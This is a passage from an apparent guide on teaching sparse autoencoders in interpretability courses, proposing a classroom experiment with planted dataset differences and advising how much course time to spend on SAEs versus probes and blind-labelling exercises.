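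Peng and colleagues think discovery is a good enough reason to teach SAEs as a research tool, and Potts doubts it. A class can test this on a small scale. The instructor splits 400 news articles into two equal sets and plants a difference between them, such as more quotations from officials in one, without telling the students what it is. Half the students compare average latent activations in the two sets. The other half read samples and may ask a language model for differences. Each student submits three hypotheses, and the instructor counts how many name the planted difference. The exercise should use several differences, because a single one might favor either method. One class can't decide the research question, but if the students using a language model clearly did better, that would be a reason to present SAEs mainly as practice in testing claims.

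### How much time

For a course of ten to fourteen weeks, about one week of work is reasonable. Two 100-minute class sessions plus the full assignment take 13 to 15 hours, or about a tenth of a fourteen-week course that asks for ten hours a week. Linear probes should come first, so that students have a baseline to compare the latents with. In a one-week bootcamp, one day is enough for the dashboard exercise and the tests on one latent. Circuits and attribution graphs are better as optional material, since ARENA's participants already struggle to finish the week.

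There is currently little reason to spend a fourth week on SAEs, since it would mostly teach details of a method whose research value is uncertain. The main transferable skills are writing falsifiable claims, looking for counterexamples and running controls, and students have practised all three by the time they study their third latent. Students who want to do research on SAEs are an exception and should go on to study feature absorption, differences between random seeds, and SAE training.

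Spending very little time is riskier, because a one-hour visit to Neuronpedia shows students the labels and top examples, which are the most persuasive parts of a dashboard, and usually leaves no time for tests that reveal their flaws. If an instructor has only an hour, the blind-labelling exercise is a better use of it than steering, because most pairs of students will find at least one sentence on which the label or their own reading fails.
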